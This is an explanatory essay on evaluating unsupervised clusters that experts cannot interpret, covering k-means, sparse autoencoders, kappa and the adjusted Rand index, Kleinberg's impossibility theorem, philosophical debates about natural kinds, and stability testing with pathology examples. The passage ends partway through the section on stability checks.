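# How to evaluate unsupervised clusters that people cannot interpret

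## What the algorithm produces, what experts do, and how their agreement is measured

Unsupervised learning is a type of machine learning in which an algorithm finds groups or patterns in data without labels. A supervised algorithm trains on examples that people have already labelled, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and evaluators can score it by how often it labels new photographs correctly. An unsupervised algorithm gets only the photographs. Biologists use unsupervised learning to look for subtypes of cancer, social scientists use it to sort large collections of text by theme, and AI researchers use it to break up the internal activity of neural networks into parts. The algorithm puts items into groups called clusters, which may not match any category people already have.

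Clusters that people cannot interpret are hard to evaluate. There is often no ground truth, meaning an answer key that people accept as correct independently of the algorithm and the human judges. It is even debatable whether a clustering can be correct at all. Evaluators usually have experts sort the same items instead, then check whether the two groupings match. But experts also disagree with one another, and a mismatch could mean that the algorithm failed or that it found something the experts overlook.

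### From measurements to clusters

A clustering algorithm works on lists of numbers. A tissue image might become a list that starts with the average width of the cell nuclei and the share of the image that nuclei cover. With $d$ measurements, each item is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and the most common distance between items $x$ and $y$ is the straight-line one:

$$\lVert x-y\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-y_i)^2}$$

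Items a short distance apart count as similar. These distances depend on the units chosen. Recording nucleus width in nanometres instead of micrometres multiplies its differences by 1,000, which makes width outweigh all the other measurements, so analysts usually rescale the measurements first.

One of the best-known clustering algorithms is k-means. The analyst picks the number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm then does the following:

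1. Choose $k$ starting points, called centres, often by taking $k$ of the items at random.
2. Assign every item to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the items assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no item changes cluster.

Suppose k-means is sorting five images with average nucleus widths of 5, 6, 7, 11 and 13 micrometres, starting with centres at 5 and 6. In the first round, only the image at 5 goes to the lower centre. The other four go to the upper one, which moves to their mean, 9.25. The images at 6 and 7 are now closer to the lower centre, so they switch, and the centres move to 6 and 12. Nothing changes after that. The sum of squared distances between the images and their centres, which k-means is designed to minimise, has fallen from 75 to 4.

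No step of k-means can raise that sum, so the procedure always stops. However, it can stop at a grouping that is not the best one, and a different start may lead to a different result. It also returns $k$ clusters even when the data contain no groups.

In current work, the measurements often come from a neural network. Seyedshahi, Rakovic and colleagues (2025), in *A histomorphological atlas of resected mesothelioma discovered by self-supervised learning*, cut 3,446 scanned slides of a cancer called mesothelioma into about 3.2 million square tiles. They trained a network, without diagnostic labels, to give similar outputs for distorted copies of the same tile, and used it to turn each tile into 128 numbers. The Leiden algorithm, which links similar items and looks for densely linked groups, then sorted the tiles into 47 clusters. No person chose what the 128 numbers should measure, so an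 evaluator can't tell why a tile is in a given cluster just by reading them.

### Topics and learned features

Two other kinds of unsupervised output raise the same problem, so for convenience we count them as clusters too. A topic model finds sets of words, called topics, that tend to occur together in a collection of documents, and represents each document as a mixture of topics. People usually name a topic by looking at its most probable words, but sometimes no name fits.

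A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does something similar to the inside of a neural network. When a language model processes a piece of text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activation vector $x$. The SAE approximates that vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the reconstruction is

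$$\hat{x}=\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,d_j+b$$

where each $d_j$ is the direction of one learned feature, $z_j$ is how strongly that feature is active on this input, and $b$ is a constant offset. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises total feature activity, which pushes most of the $z_j$ to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs for the small language model Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 features, 32 times the number of entries in the activation vector. They aimed for 80 to 320 active features at a time.

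k-means fits the same mould: it approximates each item by exactly one centre, where an SAE uses a sum of many features. The inputs on which a feature is active form its cluster, and one input can belong to many such clusters. Nobody has a list of the features that the language model "really" uses, so, Korznikov and colleagues note, it is hard to tell whether an SAE has recovered them.

### What experts do with the same items

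An expert rater, such as a pathologist sorting tissue images, also relies on cues, the properties of an item that a rater or an algorithm uses to judge it. Sometimes the profession has agreed on which cues to use and how to combine them. To assign a Gleason score for prostate cancer, for example, pathologists classify the architecture of the tissue into five numbered growth patterns, ignore the appearance of individual cells, and add the numbers of the primary and secondary patterns.

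Often the rule is much looser. For oral epithelial dysplasia, an abnormality of the mouth lining that can precede cancer, the World Health Organization's current classification lists 28 features, up from 16. It gives no explicit guidance on weighting them, as Khurram, Hunter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pattern-Anchored Diagnosis of Oral Epithelial Dysplasia*, so two pathologists could notice the same features on a slide and still grade it differently. They may not notice the same features either. A survey of 132 pathologists, cited in the paper, found that several of the architectural features were poorly recognised. Khurram and colleagues suspect that the longer list may have made pathologists' readings more variable.

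Raters also set different thresholds for assigning a label. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience independently reviewed the same 792 suspicious skin lesions. Individual pathologists diagnosed between 18.8% and 28.9% of the lesions as invasive melanoma.

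### Why a cluster can be unreadable

A cluster is readable if a person can predict which new items belong to it after seeing examples or a description. An algorithm is not limited to the cues that pathologists use, so many clusters may fail this test, and they can fail for different reasons.

People may be unable to perceive the cue that defines a cluster. For example, a slight shift in the statistics of neighbouring pixels can be consistent across thousands of images and still be invisible at any magnification.

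People may also perceive the cue but have no name for it. A description will then fail, but a set of examples might succeed, so the cluster could still prove readable. Something similar happened with "differentiated" dysplasia, in which the cells of the mouth lining mature too early but look fairly normal one by one. The pattern was always visible on the slide, but according to Khurram and colleagues, pathologists historically under-diagnosed it or mistook it for a harmless reaction. They say that recognising it explicitly identifies lesions with a high risk of becoming cancer.

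The remaining possibility is that the cluster combines too many weak cues. Suppose that 100 independent, normally distributed cues each differ between two equally common clusters by only 0.3 standard deviations. Someone who judges by one of these cues will place about 56% of items correctly. Adding up five cues raises this to 63%, and adding up all 100 raises it to 93%. A computer can easily add up 100 weak cues, but few people can, even if each cue is easy to see and has a familiar name.

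### Four explanations of a mismatch

Unreadability concerns whether people can follow a cluster. Whether the cluster reflects anything worth following is a separate question, and when a clustering disagrees with the experts there are four broad explanations:

- **Chance.** The groups reflect accidents of the sample or of the random start, and would not come back in a second run or a second sample.
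- **Artefact.** The pattern is regular but comes from how people collected or processed the data. *Self-supervised artificial intelligence predicts recurrence, metastasis and disease specific death*, a study of a common skin cancer, used much the same method as the mesothelioma atlas. The researchers first made deliberately fine clusters, identified by eye the ones full of artefacts, threw out those tiles and clustered the rest again.
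- **Real structure that the experts miss.** Yamamoto, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Automated acquisition of explainable knowledge from unannotated histopathology images*, reduced prostate slides to 100 features. Some of these captured the connective tissue outside the cancer, which pathologists do not typically assess, and the features helped to predict whether the cancer would return. (It isn't a pure case of unsupervised discovery, since the team used recurrence times when generating the features.)
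- **Real structure that is irrelevant to the purpose.** One of the most widespread patterns in the mesothelioma atlas was talc, which doctors put into the chest to stop fluid building up around the lung. The talc is really there, but it is a trace of treatment and says little about what type of tumour the patient has.

A cluster might be partly artefact and partly biology, and structure that is irrelevant to one purpose may matter for another. Clusters can also match expert categories. In lung cancer, for example, *Mapping the landscape of histomorphological cancer phenotypes using self-supervised learning* reports clusters that align closely with the tumour types and growth patterns that pathologists already recognise.

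### An invented example, and kappa

Suppose that two hospitals each supply 100 tissue images, 200 in all. An algorithm sorts the images into clusters A and B, with 100 images in each. Two pathologists, working separately and without seeing the clusters, each sort the same images into types X and Y, and each of them also ends up with 100 and 100. All the numbers are invented, and round enough to check by hand. It would be premature to compare the clusters with "the expert answer" before knowing how far the experts give the same answer. Their two sortings look like this:

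| | Pathologist 2: X | Pathologist 2: Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist 1: X | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Pathologist 1: Y | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

They agree on 170 of 200 images, or 85%. Raw percentages like this can be very misleading. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an artificial example in which one observer answers "yes" for 20 of 100 subjects and another answers "no" for all 100. They agree on 80% of the subjects, although the second observer's answers carry no information about them.

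Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the observed proportion of agreement and $p_e$ for the proportion that two unrelated raters would reach by chance if they used each category as often as these two do. Then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Each pathologist assigns X half the time, so by chance both would choose X for a quarter of the images and Y for another quarter, which makes $p_e=0.5$. Kappa is therefore $(0.85-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.70$, which means that their agreement is 70% of the way from chance to perfect. Bland's standard error for kappa, $\sqrt{p_o(1-p_o)/\big(n(1-p_e)^2\big)}$, is about 0.05 here, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.80.

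Is 0.70 good? A much-used scale by Landis and Koch labels anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but they gave no evidence for the cut-offs, and Bland treats such scales as only a guide. Comparison with real pathologists is more useful, and by that standard 0.70 is realistic and towards the high end:

- For the 792 skin lesions, Haggenmüller and colleagues found a kappa of 0.701 (they used Fleiss' version, which handles more than two raters). All eight pathologists agreed on only 53.5% of the lesions. For non-invasive melanoma, the hardest category, kappa was 0.428.
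- When three pathologists described the 47 mesothelioma clusters, Seyedshahi and colleagues found kappas between 0.2 and 0.6, depending on the property.
- For three-tier grading of oral dysplasia, Khurram and colleagues cite values of 0.22 to 0.31. They also warn that raising agreement need not make the grades better at predicting cancer.

Kappa depends on how common each category is, so comparing it between studies requires care. Suppose, as in a simple model of Bland's, that each image is truly either X or not X, and that each pathologist independently gets about 92% of them right. The two will then agree on 85% of images, however common X is. The expected kappa is 0.70 if half the images are X, but only about 0.31 if one in 20 is, because chance agreement is much higher. In *Towards a New Standard*, a study of a microscope for checking tissue margins during breast cancer surgery, two pathologists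 agreed 84.2% of the time on whether an image contained artefacts, but kappa was only 0.355. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about three-quarters of the images.

### Comparing groupings whose names do not match

The calculation above worked because both pathologists meant the same things by the names X and Y. Kappa counts an agreement only when both give an image the same name. If Pathologist 2 had kept the same two groups of images but swapped their names, the observed agreement would be 15% and kappa would be −0.70.

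An algorithm's cluster labels, such as "A" and "B", are arbitrary, and another run of k-means might swap them. To compute kappa, an evaluator must first decide whether A corresponds to X or to Y. With two clusters, the natural choice is whichever matching gives the higher kappa, but this slightly inflates the result. With 200 images and two equal groups, a purely random sorting would average a kappa of about 0.06 under the better matching, instead of zero. Choosing the matching on some of the images and computing kappa on the others avoids this bias. The number of possible matchings grows rapidly with more clusters, and if there are 47 clusters and three expert types, no one-to-one matching exists.

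The adjusted Rand index (ARI) avoids the problem by looking at pairs of items. For any two images, one can ask whether a given sorting puts them in the same group, and the answer doesn't depend on what the groups are called. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of images in group $i$ of one sorting and group $j$ of the other, let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the group sizes in the two sortings, and let $n$ be the total. The number of pairs in a group of $m$ images is $\binom{m}{2}=m(m-1)/2$. Then

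$$\text{ARI}=\frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2}-E}{\frac12\left[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}+\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\right]-E},\qquad E=\frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\,\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

$E$ is the average number of pairs that would be together in both sortings if one shuffled the labels at random while keeping the group sizes fixed.

For the two pathologists:

- Pairs together in both sortings: $2\binom{85}{2}+2\binom{15}{2}=7{,}140+210=7{,}350$.
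- Pairs together in each pathologist's own sorting: $2\binom{100}{2}=9{,}900$.
- All pairs: $\binom{200}{2}=19{,}900$, so $E=9{,}900^2/19{,}900\approx 4{,}925$.

This gives $\text{ARI}=(7{,}350-4{,}925)/(9{,}900-4{,}925)\approx 0.49$.

*Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations* (Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson, 2026) treats kappa and ARI as two cases of the same adjustment, which subtracts the expected value under chance from a raw score and divides the result by the gap between the maximum score and that expected value. Kappa equals 1 only when the two sets of labels are identical, while ARI also equals 1 when they differ only in the names of the labels. In *On the Equivalence of Cohen’s Kappa and the Hubert-Arabie Adjusted Rand Index*, Warrens (2008) proved that ARI is kappa computed on pairs of items. In the example, the pathologists agree on putting 7,350 pairs together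 and keeping 7,450 apart. Pathologist 1 alone puts another 2,550 pairs together, and Pathologist 2 alone puts a different 2,550 together. Kappa on that two-by-two table is again 0.49.

The same two pathologists score 0.70 on kappa and 0.49 on ARI. The kappa scale's label of "moderate" agreement doesn't apply to the 0.49, because with two equal groups ARI is very nearly the square of kappa. The two sortings treat a pair of images the same way if the pathologists agree on both images or disagree on both, which happens with probability about $0.85^2+0.15^2=0.745$. Chance gives 0.5, and $(0.745-0.5)/0.5=0.49=0.70^2$. Squaring also removes the sign, so swapping the group names doesn't change ARI.

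ARI can also handle different numbers of groups, but it penalizes the difference. If an algorithm reproduced one pathologist's Y exactly and split that pathologist's X into two subtypes of 50 images each, no image would be on the wrong side of the X/Y boundary, but ARI would be only 0.75. Lippitt and colleagues describe a hierarchical variant that replaces the average in the denominator with the smaller of the two sums, and equals 1 whenever one grouping is an exact subdivision of the other. When an algorithm returns dozens of clusters and the experts use a handful of types, computing both versions seems worthwhile, since a low ordinary ARI could come from real disagreement or just from finer sorting.

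## Decide what would make a clustering right

An ARI of 0.75 can be good or bad, depending on what the clusters are for. In the case above, the algorithm got that score by copying a pathologist's sorting except that it split type X into two subtypes. A hospital that wanted software to reproduce the pathologist's types would count the split as an error, while a hospital looking for subtypes of X might count it as a discovery. The evaluator therefore has to decide the purpose of the clusters before computing any score, and preferably before seeing them.

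The philosopher David Watson illustrates this with photographs of cats and dogs. If the collection contains two breeds of each animal, two clusters should give the species and four should give the breeds. Watson regards both results as right, because each answers a different question. Yet the two groupings agree rather poorly. With 25 photographs of each breed, 1,200 pairs of photographs share a breed, 2,450 pairs share a species, and there are 4,950 pairs in all. The number of shared pairs expected by chance is $E=1{,}200\times 2{,}450/4{,}950\approx 594$, so

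$$\text{ARI}=\frac{1{,}200-594}{1{,}825-594}\approx 0.49$$

The two pathologists in the invented example had the same ARI, and they really did disagree, about 30 images.

Each breed belongs to a single species, but an algorithm could also separate indoor photographs from outdoor ones, and each of those groups could include animals of any breed or species. For the 200 tissue images, there are $2^{199}-1$ ways to make two groups, or about $8\times10^{59}$. Nearly all of them are worthless, but several could be right for different purposes. Computer scientists have looked for a general standard that would pick out the right one without reference to any purpose.

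### Three reasonable requirements that conflict

The best-known result is negative. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, treated a clustering method as a function $f$. Its input is a table $d$ of the distances between items, and its output $f(d)$ is a division of the items into clusters. He proposed three properties that any such function should have:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the clusters unchanged, so $f(\lambda d)=f(d)$.
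- Richness: for every possible division of the items, some table of distances makes $f$ return it.
- Consistency: suppose $f$ returns certain clusters, and someone then shrinks distances within those clusters and stretches distances between them (or leaves some alone). Then $f$ still returns the same clusters.

Kleinberg proved that no function has all three properties. *Theory of Clustering*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, gives a short proof that needs only three items. Richness means that some table of distances, say 3, 4 and 5, makes $f$ keep all three items apart. It also means that some other table makes $f$ put the first two items together and leave the third alone. In that table, say the first two are 1 apart and each is 6 from the third.

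Multiplying the second table by 10 gives 10, 60 and 60. By scale invariance, $f$ must still put the first two items together. But every distance is now larger than in the first table, where each item was its own cluster and all distances were therefore between clusters. By consistency, $f$ must keep all three items apart, which contradicts the grouping that scale invariance requires. The particular numbers don't matter, because a large enough multiplier always exists.

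Any two of the properties are compatible. Kleinberg showed this with single linkage, a method that starts with every item alone and repeatedly joins the two groups with the shortest gap between them. It lacks only richness if it stops at a fixed number of clusters, only scale invariance if it stops once the next gap exceeds a fixed distance, and only consistency if it stops once the next gap exceeds a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data. k-means with a fixed $k$ lacks both richness and consistency.

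The theorem rules out only one kind of universal method, so it is too strong to read it as proof that clustering is arbitrary, as people sometimes do. But the problem is also worse in one way than the theorem suggests, because scale invariance covers only changes that multiply every distance by the same factor. Changing the units of nucleus width alone doesn't do that, so none of the three properties protects the clusters from it. Even a function with all three properties would leave open which measurements to use and how much weight to give each.

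### Scoring a clustering instead of producing one

*Measures of Clustering Quality* (Ackerman and Ben-David, 2008) argued that the trouble lay in how Kleinberg had formulated consistency. For example, suppose a method divides points on a line into six tight groups, at positions 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. If the groups then move to 0, 10, 1,000, 1,010, 2,000 and 2,010, no distance within a group changes and no distance between groups shrinks. Consistency therefore requires the method to return the same six clusters, even though most people would now see three.

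Ackerman and Ben-David therefore applied the properties to quality measures, which take a data set and a proposed clustering and return a score. Consistency then requires only that the move doesn't worsen the six-cluster grouping's score, so the three-cluster grouping's score may improve by more and overtake it. With this change, the three properties no longer conflict. Ackerman and Ben-David also add a fourth, which excludes measures that favour grouping two particular items because of which items they are.

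The relative margin is one measure that has all four properties. It uses one item from each cluster as that cluster's centre. For every other item, it divides the distance to the nearest centre by the distance to the second nearest, then averages these ratios. The centres are the items that make this average lowest. Lower values are better. In the k-means example, the final clusters of nucleus widths are {5, 6, 7} and {11, 13}. With 6 and 13 as centres, the ratios for 5, 7 and 11 are 1/8, 1/6 and 2/5, and their average is 0.23.

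Unlike the sum that k-means minimises, this score can sensibly compare different numbers of clusters. The lowest values that any grouping of the five widths can reach are:

| Number of clusters | k-means sum of squares | Relative margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The k-means sum keeps falling as clusters are added, and reaches zero when every image has its own cluster. The relative margin is best at three clusters, with 11 and 13 separated.

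That doesn't make three the right number. Ackerman and Ben-David offer another measure with the same four properties, called the weakest link. It divides the largest jump needed to travel between items of the same cluster by the shortest distance between clusters. The two-cluster grouping scores 2/4 and the three-cluster grouping scores 1/2, so they tie. Two measures can therefore satisfy the same axioms and still rank groupings of the same five numbers differently. The axioms also make no reference to people, so a cluster that no expert recognises can get an excellent score, and so can one that merely separates two brands of scanner.

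Another way around Kleinberg's theorem is to return a tree of nested clusters, so that nobody has to choose between grouping by species and grouping by breed. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (2026) proves that uncountably many methods of this type satisfy versions of all three properties. Some of these methods always produce a more detailed version of another method's tree, but no single method refines all the others, and uncountably many of the most refined ones are incompatible with each other. The evaluator therefore still has to decide which tree to use, even without having to choose a number of clusters.

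The evaluator could choose an objective, such as the k-means sum, and define the correct grouping as the one with the best score. This definition is precise, but it may be impossible to find out which grouping meets it. *Universal NP-Hardness of Clustering under General Utilities* (2026) argues that for any sufficiently expressive objective, finding the best grouping is intractable in general, and no general internal check can certify that a grouping is the best without solving the same search problem. Trying every two-way split of the 200 images at a billion splits per second would take around $10^{43}$ years. Results like this concern the hardest cases, and well-separated groups may be easy to find. Still, a disappointing cluster could come from a failed search rather than a bad objective, so it makes sense to run the algorithm from many starting points before judging the objective.

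### Truth that depends on the aim

Ulrike von Luxburg, Robert Williamson and Isabelle Guyon argued in *Clustering: Science or Art?* (2012) that evaluators should judge a clustering by its end use and stop trying to rank clustering methods independently of any application. Whether experts need to recognise a cluster then depends on the use. If a website shows one picture to represent each cluster in an image library, users have to see how that picture resembles the rest of its cluster, so a cluster they can't interpret fails. But a hospital deciding which patients to scan more often can use clusters that nobody can interpret, as long as they pick out the right patients.

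This works less well for exploratory research, where nobody knows the end use yet. A cluster can also be useful for a reason unrelated to what the researchers think they have found. *What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) addresses both problems by distinguishing two aims. Researchers with a constructive aim want a convenient division, whether or not the boundaries are real. For example, a company can divide its customers into market segments even if the customers vary smoothly. Researchers with a realist aim want clusters that match a real structure, such as species.

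Researchers with a realist aim still have to decide which structure they mean and how it should show up in the data. Hennig's example is a species defined by interbreeding. Biologists rarely have data on who can breed with whom, so they use genes or body measurements instead. In those data, two populations of one species that live far apart may look like two clusters. Conversely, a tumour subtype defined by a mutation may leave so little trace in tissue images that no clustering of the images would reveal it.

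Hennig lists 13 characteristics that researchers might want clusters to have. They include small distances within clusters, large distances between them, a good central example for each cluster, stability, similar sizes, and clusters that can be described with few variables. These characteristics can conflict. For example, a long, thin region full of points is a natural cluster for someone who wants gaps between clusters, but its two ends may be very far apart, and no single item represents it well.

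Complete knowledge of the data would not remove the conflict, because the number of clusters depends on what kind of cluster someone wants. Hennig constructs a two-dimensional distribution by adding five bell-shaped components. Two of these have the same centre, so the distribution has only four peaks. Two of the peaks are so close, with such a shallow valley between them, that a suitable density cut-off shows only three dense regions. k-means with $k=5$ divides the distribution differently again, splitting what looks like a single group. Someone who wants to represent each item by the nearest of five centres should accept that division even though it looks odd.

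Hennig makes a related complaint about tests on data with known classes, such as measurements of 150 iris plants from three subspecies. Researchers hide the subspecies, run an algorithm and count how many plants it sorts into the right subspecies. But the known classes may not form clusters in the measurements, and they may not be the only real classes in the data. The same is true of types X and Y, so whether it matters that an algorithm fails to reproduce them depends on what the algorithm is for.

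If a clustering is right whenever it serves some aim, an evaluator could look at the clusters, find an aim they happen to serve, and announce a success. Hennig's answer is that researchers must declare their aims openly, and should choose variables because they matter to the question, not because they produce a favoured result. He also draws on the philosopher Hasok Chang's view that reality is whatever isn't subject to one's will, so researchers can't choose what they find even though they choose the question.

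People often discover what they want from a clustering only after seeing one that doesn't provide it. Hennig, who has advised many researchers, describes some who realised that small clusters were useless to them only after their preferred method had produced some. He allows them to change their aims, but they will then normally need to confirm the result on new or held-back data. That rule seems right, and it is more realistic than forbidding any change of aims.

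The aims of a clustering needn't be purely scientific. Brigandt's *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About ‘Natural Kinds’* argues that philosophers should study any kind together with the human aims behind it, including ethical and environmental ones. For tumour types, an ethical aim might be to avoid clusters that work well only for patients at wealthy hospitals. A statistical score won't account for this aim unless someone designs it to.

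### Do clustering algorithms find natural kinds?

All this assumes that no clustering is right regardless of what the evaluator wants. A natural kind is a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than people's interests. Chemical elements and biological species are the standard candidates, though philosophers dispute even those. If tumours came in natural kinds, there might be a right clustering whatever the evaluator wanted, and an algorithm might find it before any pathologist did.

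Watson thinks clustering helps people find natural kinds. *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* (Mollema, 2024) reconstructs his claim as saying that people learn to identify natural kinds "via clustering algorithms, or something very much like them". Watson rejects the stronger idea that natural kinds are simply whatever an ideal algorithm would find, because some kinds may be impossible to compute. He also expects natural kinds to support predictions about new cases and to take part in natural laws, and running an algorithm guarantees neither. A new cluster is therefore a hypothesis that still needs testing. Experts' failure to recognise it may slightly lower initial confidence in it, but doesn't count as a test.

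Tom Sterkenburg, another philosopher, raised two objections. First, someone has to choose the distance before the algorithm can start. The algorithm won't return natural kinds unless that distance is well chosen, so the credit for finding them belongs to whoever chose it. Second, clustering lacks clear criteria of success. Supervised learning has theorems about how well a method will predict new examples, given certain assumptions, but clustering has few comparable results. Sterkenburg cites Kleinberg's theorem as a sign that no ideal clustering method exists.

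The first objection still applies to systems like the one behind the mesothelioma atlas. Nobody chose what the network's 128 numbers should measure, but the researchers chose which distortions it learned to ignore. If the distortions include changes of colour, for instance, the network learns to give colour little weight. This is still a choice about similarity, made at an earlier stage where it is harder to notice. The second objection relies too heavily on Kleinberg, because the conflict between his properties disappears when they are applied to quality measures. The complaint about missing criteria still holds, because those measures can give conflicting results.

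Watson (2023) answered both points in *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg’s Commentary*. He agreed that it would be "bogus" to claim that all clustering algorithms identify natural kinds, but defended the claim that some do. He argued that decisions such as which distance to use are part of the algorithm. Supervised learning also needs someone to decide what error to minimise, and if all such decisions count as external, little remains of the idea of an algorithm. On criteria, he said that the theory is still underdeveloped, but that researchers can already test whether clusters are stable and whether they generalise to new data.

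Whether the distance counts as part of the algorithm matters little to an evaluator, because somebody chose it and a different choice may change the clusters. *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short comment from HLRS, the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, makes a more modest claim: some algorithms can construct some clusters, and a person must then identify them with natural kinds. Watson comes close to accepting this, and his disagreement with the comment is more about terminology than procedure. He wants other methods to corroborate the clusters, for example by checking whether patients in different clusters survive for different lengths of time.

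Watson's two criteria are also too weak to establish a natural kind without that outside check. If two hospitals stain their slides differently, clusters that separate the stains could return in every subsample and sort new slides from the same hospitals perfectly. Some philosophers define natural kinds as stable clusters of properties and hope to avoid metaphysics, but Kendig and Grey, in *Can the Epistemic Value of Natural Kinds Be Explained Independently*, argue that nobody can assess the stability of a property cluster without a view of what accounts for it. They mean stability under hypothetical changes to the world, which isn't quite what a statistician tests by resampling. Their point still applies, because someone has to decide whether a cluster should survive a new sample of patients, a new stain or a new hospital, and that depends on what the cluster is supposed to be.

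Mollema argues against Sterkenburg that methods can be useful for identifying kinds without being ideal, and that which groupings are natural kinds is an empirical matter, not a property of an algorithm. Mollema also argues against Watson that "something very much like them" covers almost any mental process, and that human categories don't match nature neatly in the first place. For example, people use the word "water" for many liquids that contain much besides H₂O. Mollema would therefore drop the word "natural" and say only that we identify kinds this way.

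The reply to Sterkenburg is convincing, but the water example shows less than Mollema needs. The example concerns how people use everyday words, which tells us little about a cluster of tumours that researchers have tested against survival.

### Clusters beyond expert recognition

Two other accounts of natural kinds help show what would count in favour of a cluster that only the algorithm finds. *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks* (Franklin-Hall, 2015) describes natural kinds as categories that would serve agents with many different aims and capacities, including ones that people don't now have. On this account, a cluster's claim to be a natural kind depends on whether it is useful for more than one purpose, not on whether pathologists can see it. A cluster that predicted recurrence, response to a drug and the presence of a mutation would have a much stronger claim than one that predicted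 only recurrence.

*Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds* (2019) requires a classification to achieve the function that people give it, and to do so because of how the world is, not just how people think about it. Clusters that people don't recognise can meet both conditions, but so can artefacts, because a difference between two stains is also part of the world. If two hospitals use different stains and one treats sicker patients, clusters that separate the stains could predict recurrence at those hospitals but would stop doing so at a third. So the stated function has to include where the clusters are supposed to work.

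Mollema thinks that if Watson's claim were true, algorithms would probably become better than people at identifying natural kinds, and people would have reason to defer to them in dividing up the world. Mollema restricts the claim to mere "kinds" partly to resist that conclusion.

If clusters predicted recurrence better than pathologists' types, in new patients and at new hospitals, doctors would have a good reason to rely on them for predicting recurrence, whether or not the clusters were natural kinds. Even if they were natural kinds, it wouldn't follow that doctors should use them for everything. A doctor could trust clusters A and B for prognosis and keep using types X and Y to choose a drug. This limited deference depends on the clusters' track record for a stated purpose, and it doesn't extend to choosing the purpose.

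### A statement of aim for the 200 images

In the invented example, suppose that each of the 200 images comes from a different patient, that about 30% of the patients have a recurrence within five years, and that doctors would change treatment if the rates in clusters A and B differed by 20 percentage points. Before anyone looks at the recurrence data, the evaluators should work out which results could count against the clusters. With 100 patients in each cluster, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about

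$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{100}+\frac{0.3\times0.7}{100}}\approx0.065$$

so the 95% margin of error is about 13 points. An observed difference below 7 points would therefore rule out a true difference of 20. One above 13 points would be evidence of some real difference, and anything in between would leave the matter open. If the doctors had cared about differences as small as 10 points, even an observed difference of zero would not have ruled them out, and the evaluators would have needed more patients before they could call the clusters a failure.

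Their statement might read:

> At both hospitals, clusters A and B should separate patients with a higher risk of recurrence within five years from those with a lower risk. The clusters don't need to match types X and Y or be recognisable by eye. We have fixed the measurements, the distance and the number of clusters, and have not seen any recurrence data. The clusters fail if their recurrence rates differ by less than 7 percentage points, or if a larger difference disappears when we compare patients within the same hospital. We will treat a difference of 7 to 13 points as inconclusive.

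A hospital that already sorts tumours into X and Y might want a stricter aim, that A and B predict recurrence among patients with the same tumour type. That would require more patients, because each comparison would use only part of the sample. If the evaluators adopt the stricter aim only after seeing the recurrence data, Hennig's rule applies, and they should test it on patients whose results they haven't seen.

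## Check that the clusters recur and could not come from structureless data

k-means will return two clusters from any 200 images, and also from 200 rows of random numbers. Before the evaluators ask pathologists to study clusters A and B, or wait five years for recurrences, they should find out whether A and B could be accidents of the sample. They can do this without any human reader. They can score how well separated the clusters are, repeat the clustering on altered data, try to predict the clusters of new items, and run the whole procedure on data that contain no groups. That last comparison is essential, because data without groups can do well on everything else.

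### An internal score: the silhouette

The silhouette is an internal score, like the relative margin. It compares an item's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. For item $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other items in its cluster. Let $b_i$ be its average distance to the items of another cluster, taking whichever cluster makes this average smallest. Then

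$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

A value near 1 means the item is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. A value of 0 means it is on the boundary, and a negative value means it is closer, on average, to another cluster. The clustering's score is the mean over all items.

In the k-means example, the five nucleus widths form the clusters {5, 6, 7} and {11, 13}. The image with width 7 is on average 1.5 from the other images in its cluster and 5 from those in the other cluster, so its silhouette is $(5-1.5)/5=0.7$. The mean silhouette over the five images is 0.73.

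This sounds high, but five images are very few, and another five might fall into different groups or none.

### Repeating the clustering

Stability is how far the same clusters return when something that shouldn't matter changes. Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, measure it as follows:

1. Draw two random subsamples of the items.
2. For each subsample, pick at random one of several reasonable ways to prepare the data, such as which measurements to keep and how to fill in missing values.
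3. Cluster each subsample separately.
4. Compute the ARI between the two clusterings on the items that are in both subsamples.
5. Repeat many times and average.

Many stability tests vary only the sample. Also varying the data preparation is clearly better, because two competent analysts would rarely prepare the same data the same way.

To look for stars with a common origin, Chang and colleagues applied the procedure to 3,286 stars, each described by the abundances of up to 19 chemical elements. They tried three families of clustering algorithm and every number of clusters from 2 to 30. The most stable result had two clusters, which largely separated iron-rich young stars from iron-poor old ones. Astronomers already knew about that division, so the team turned to another very stable result, the eight clusters found by k-means.

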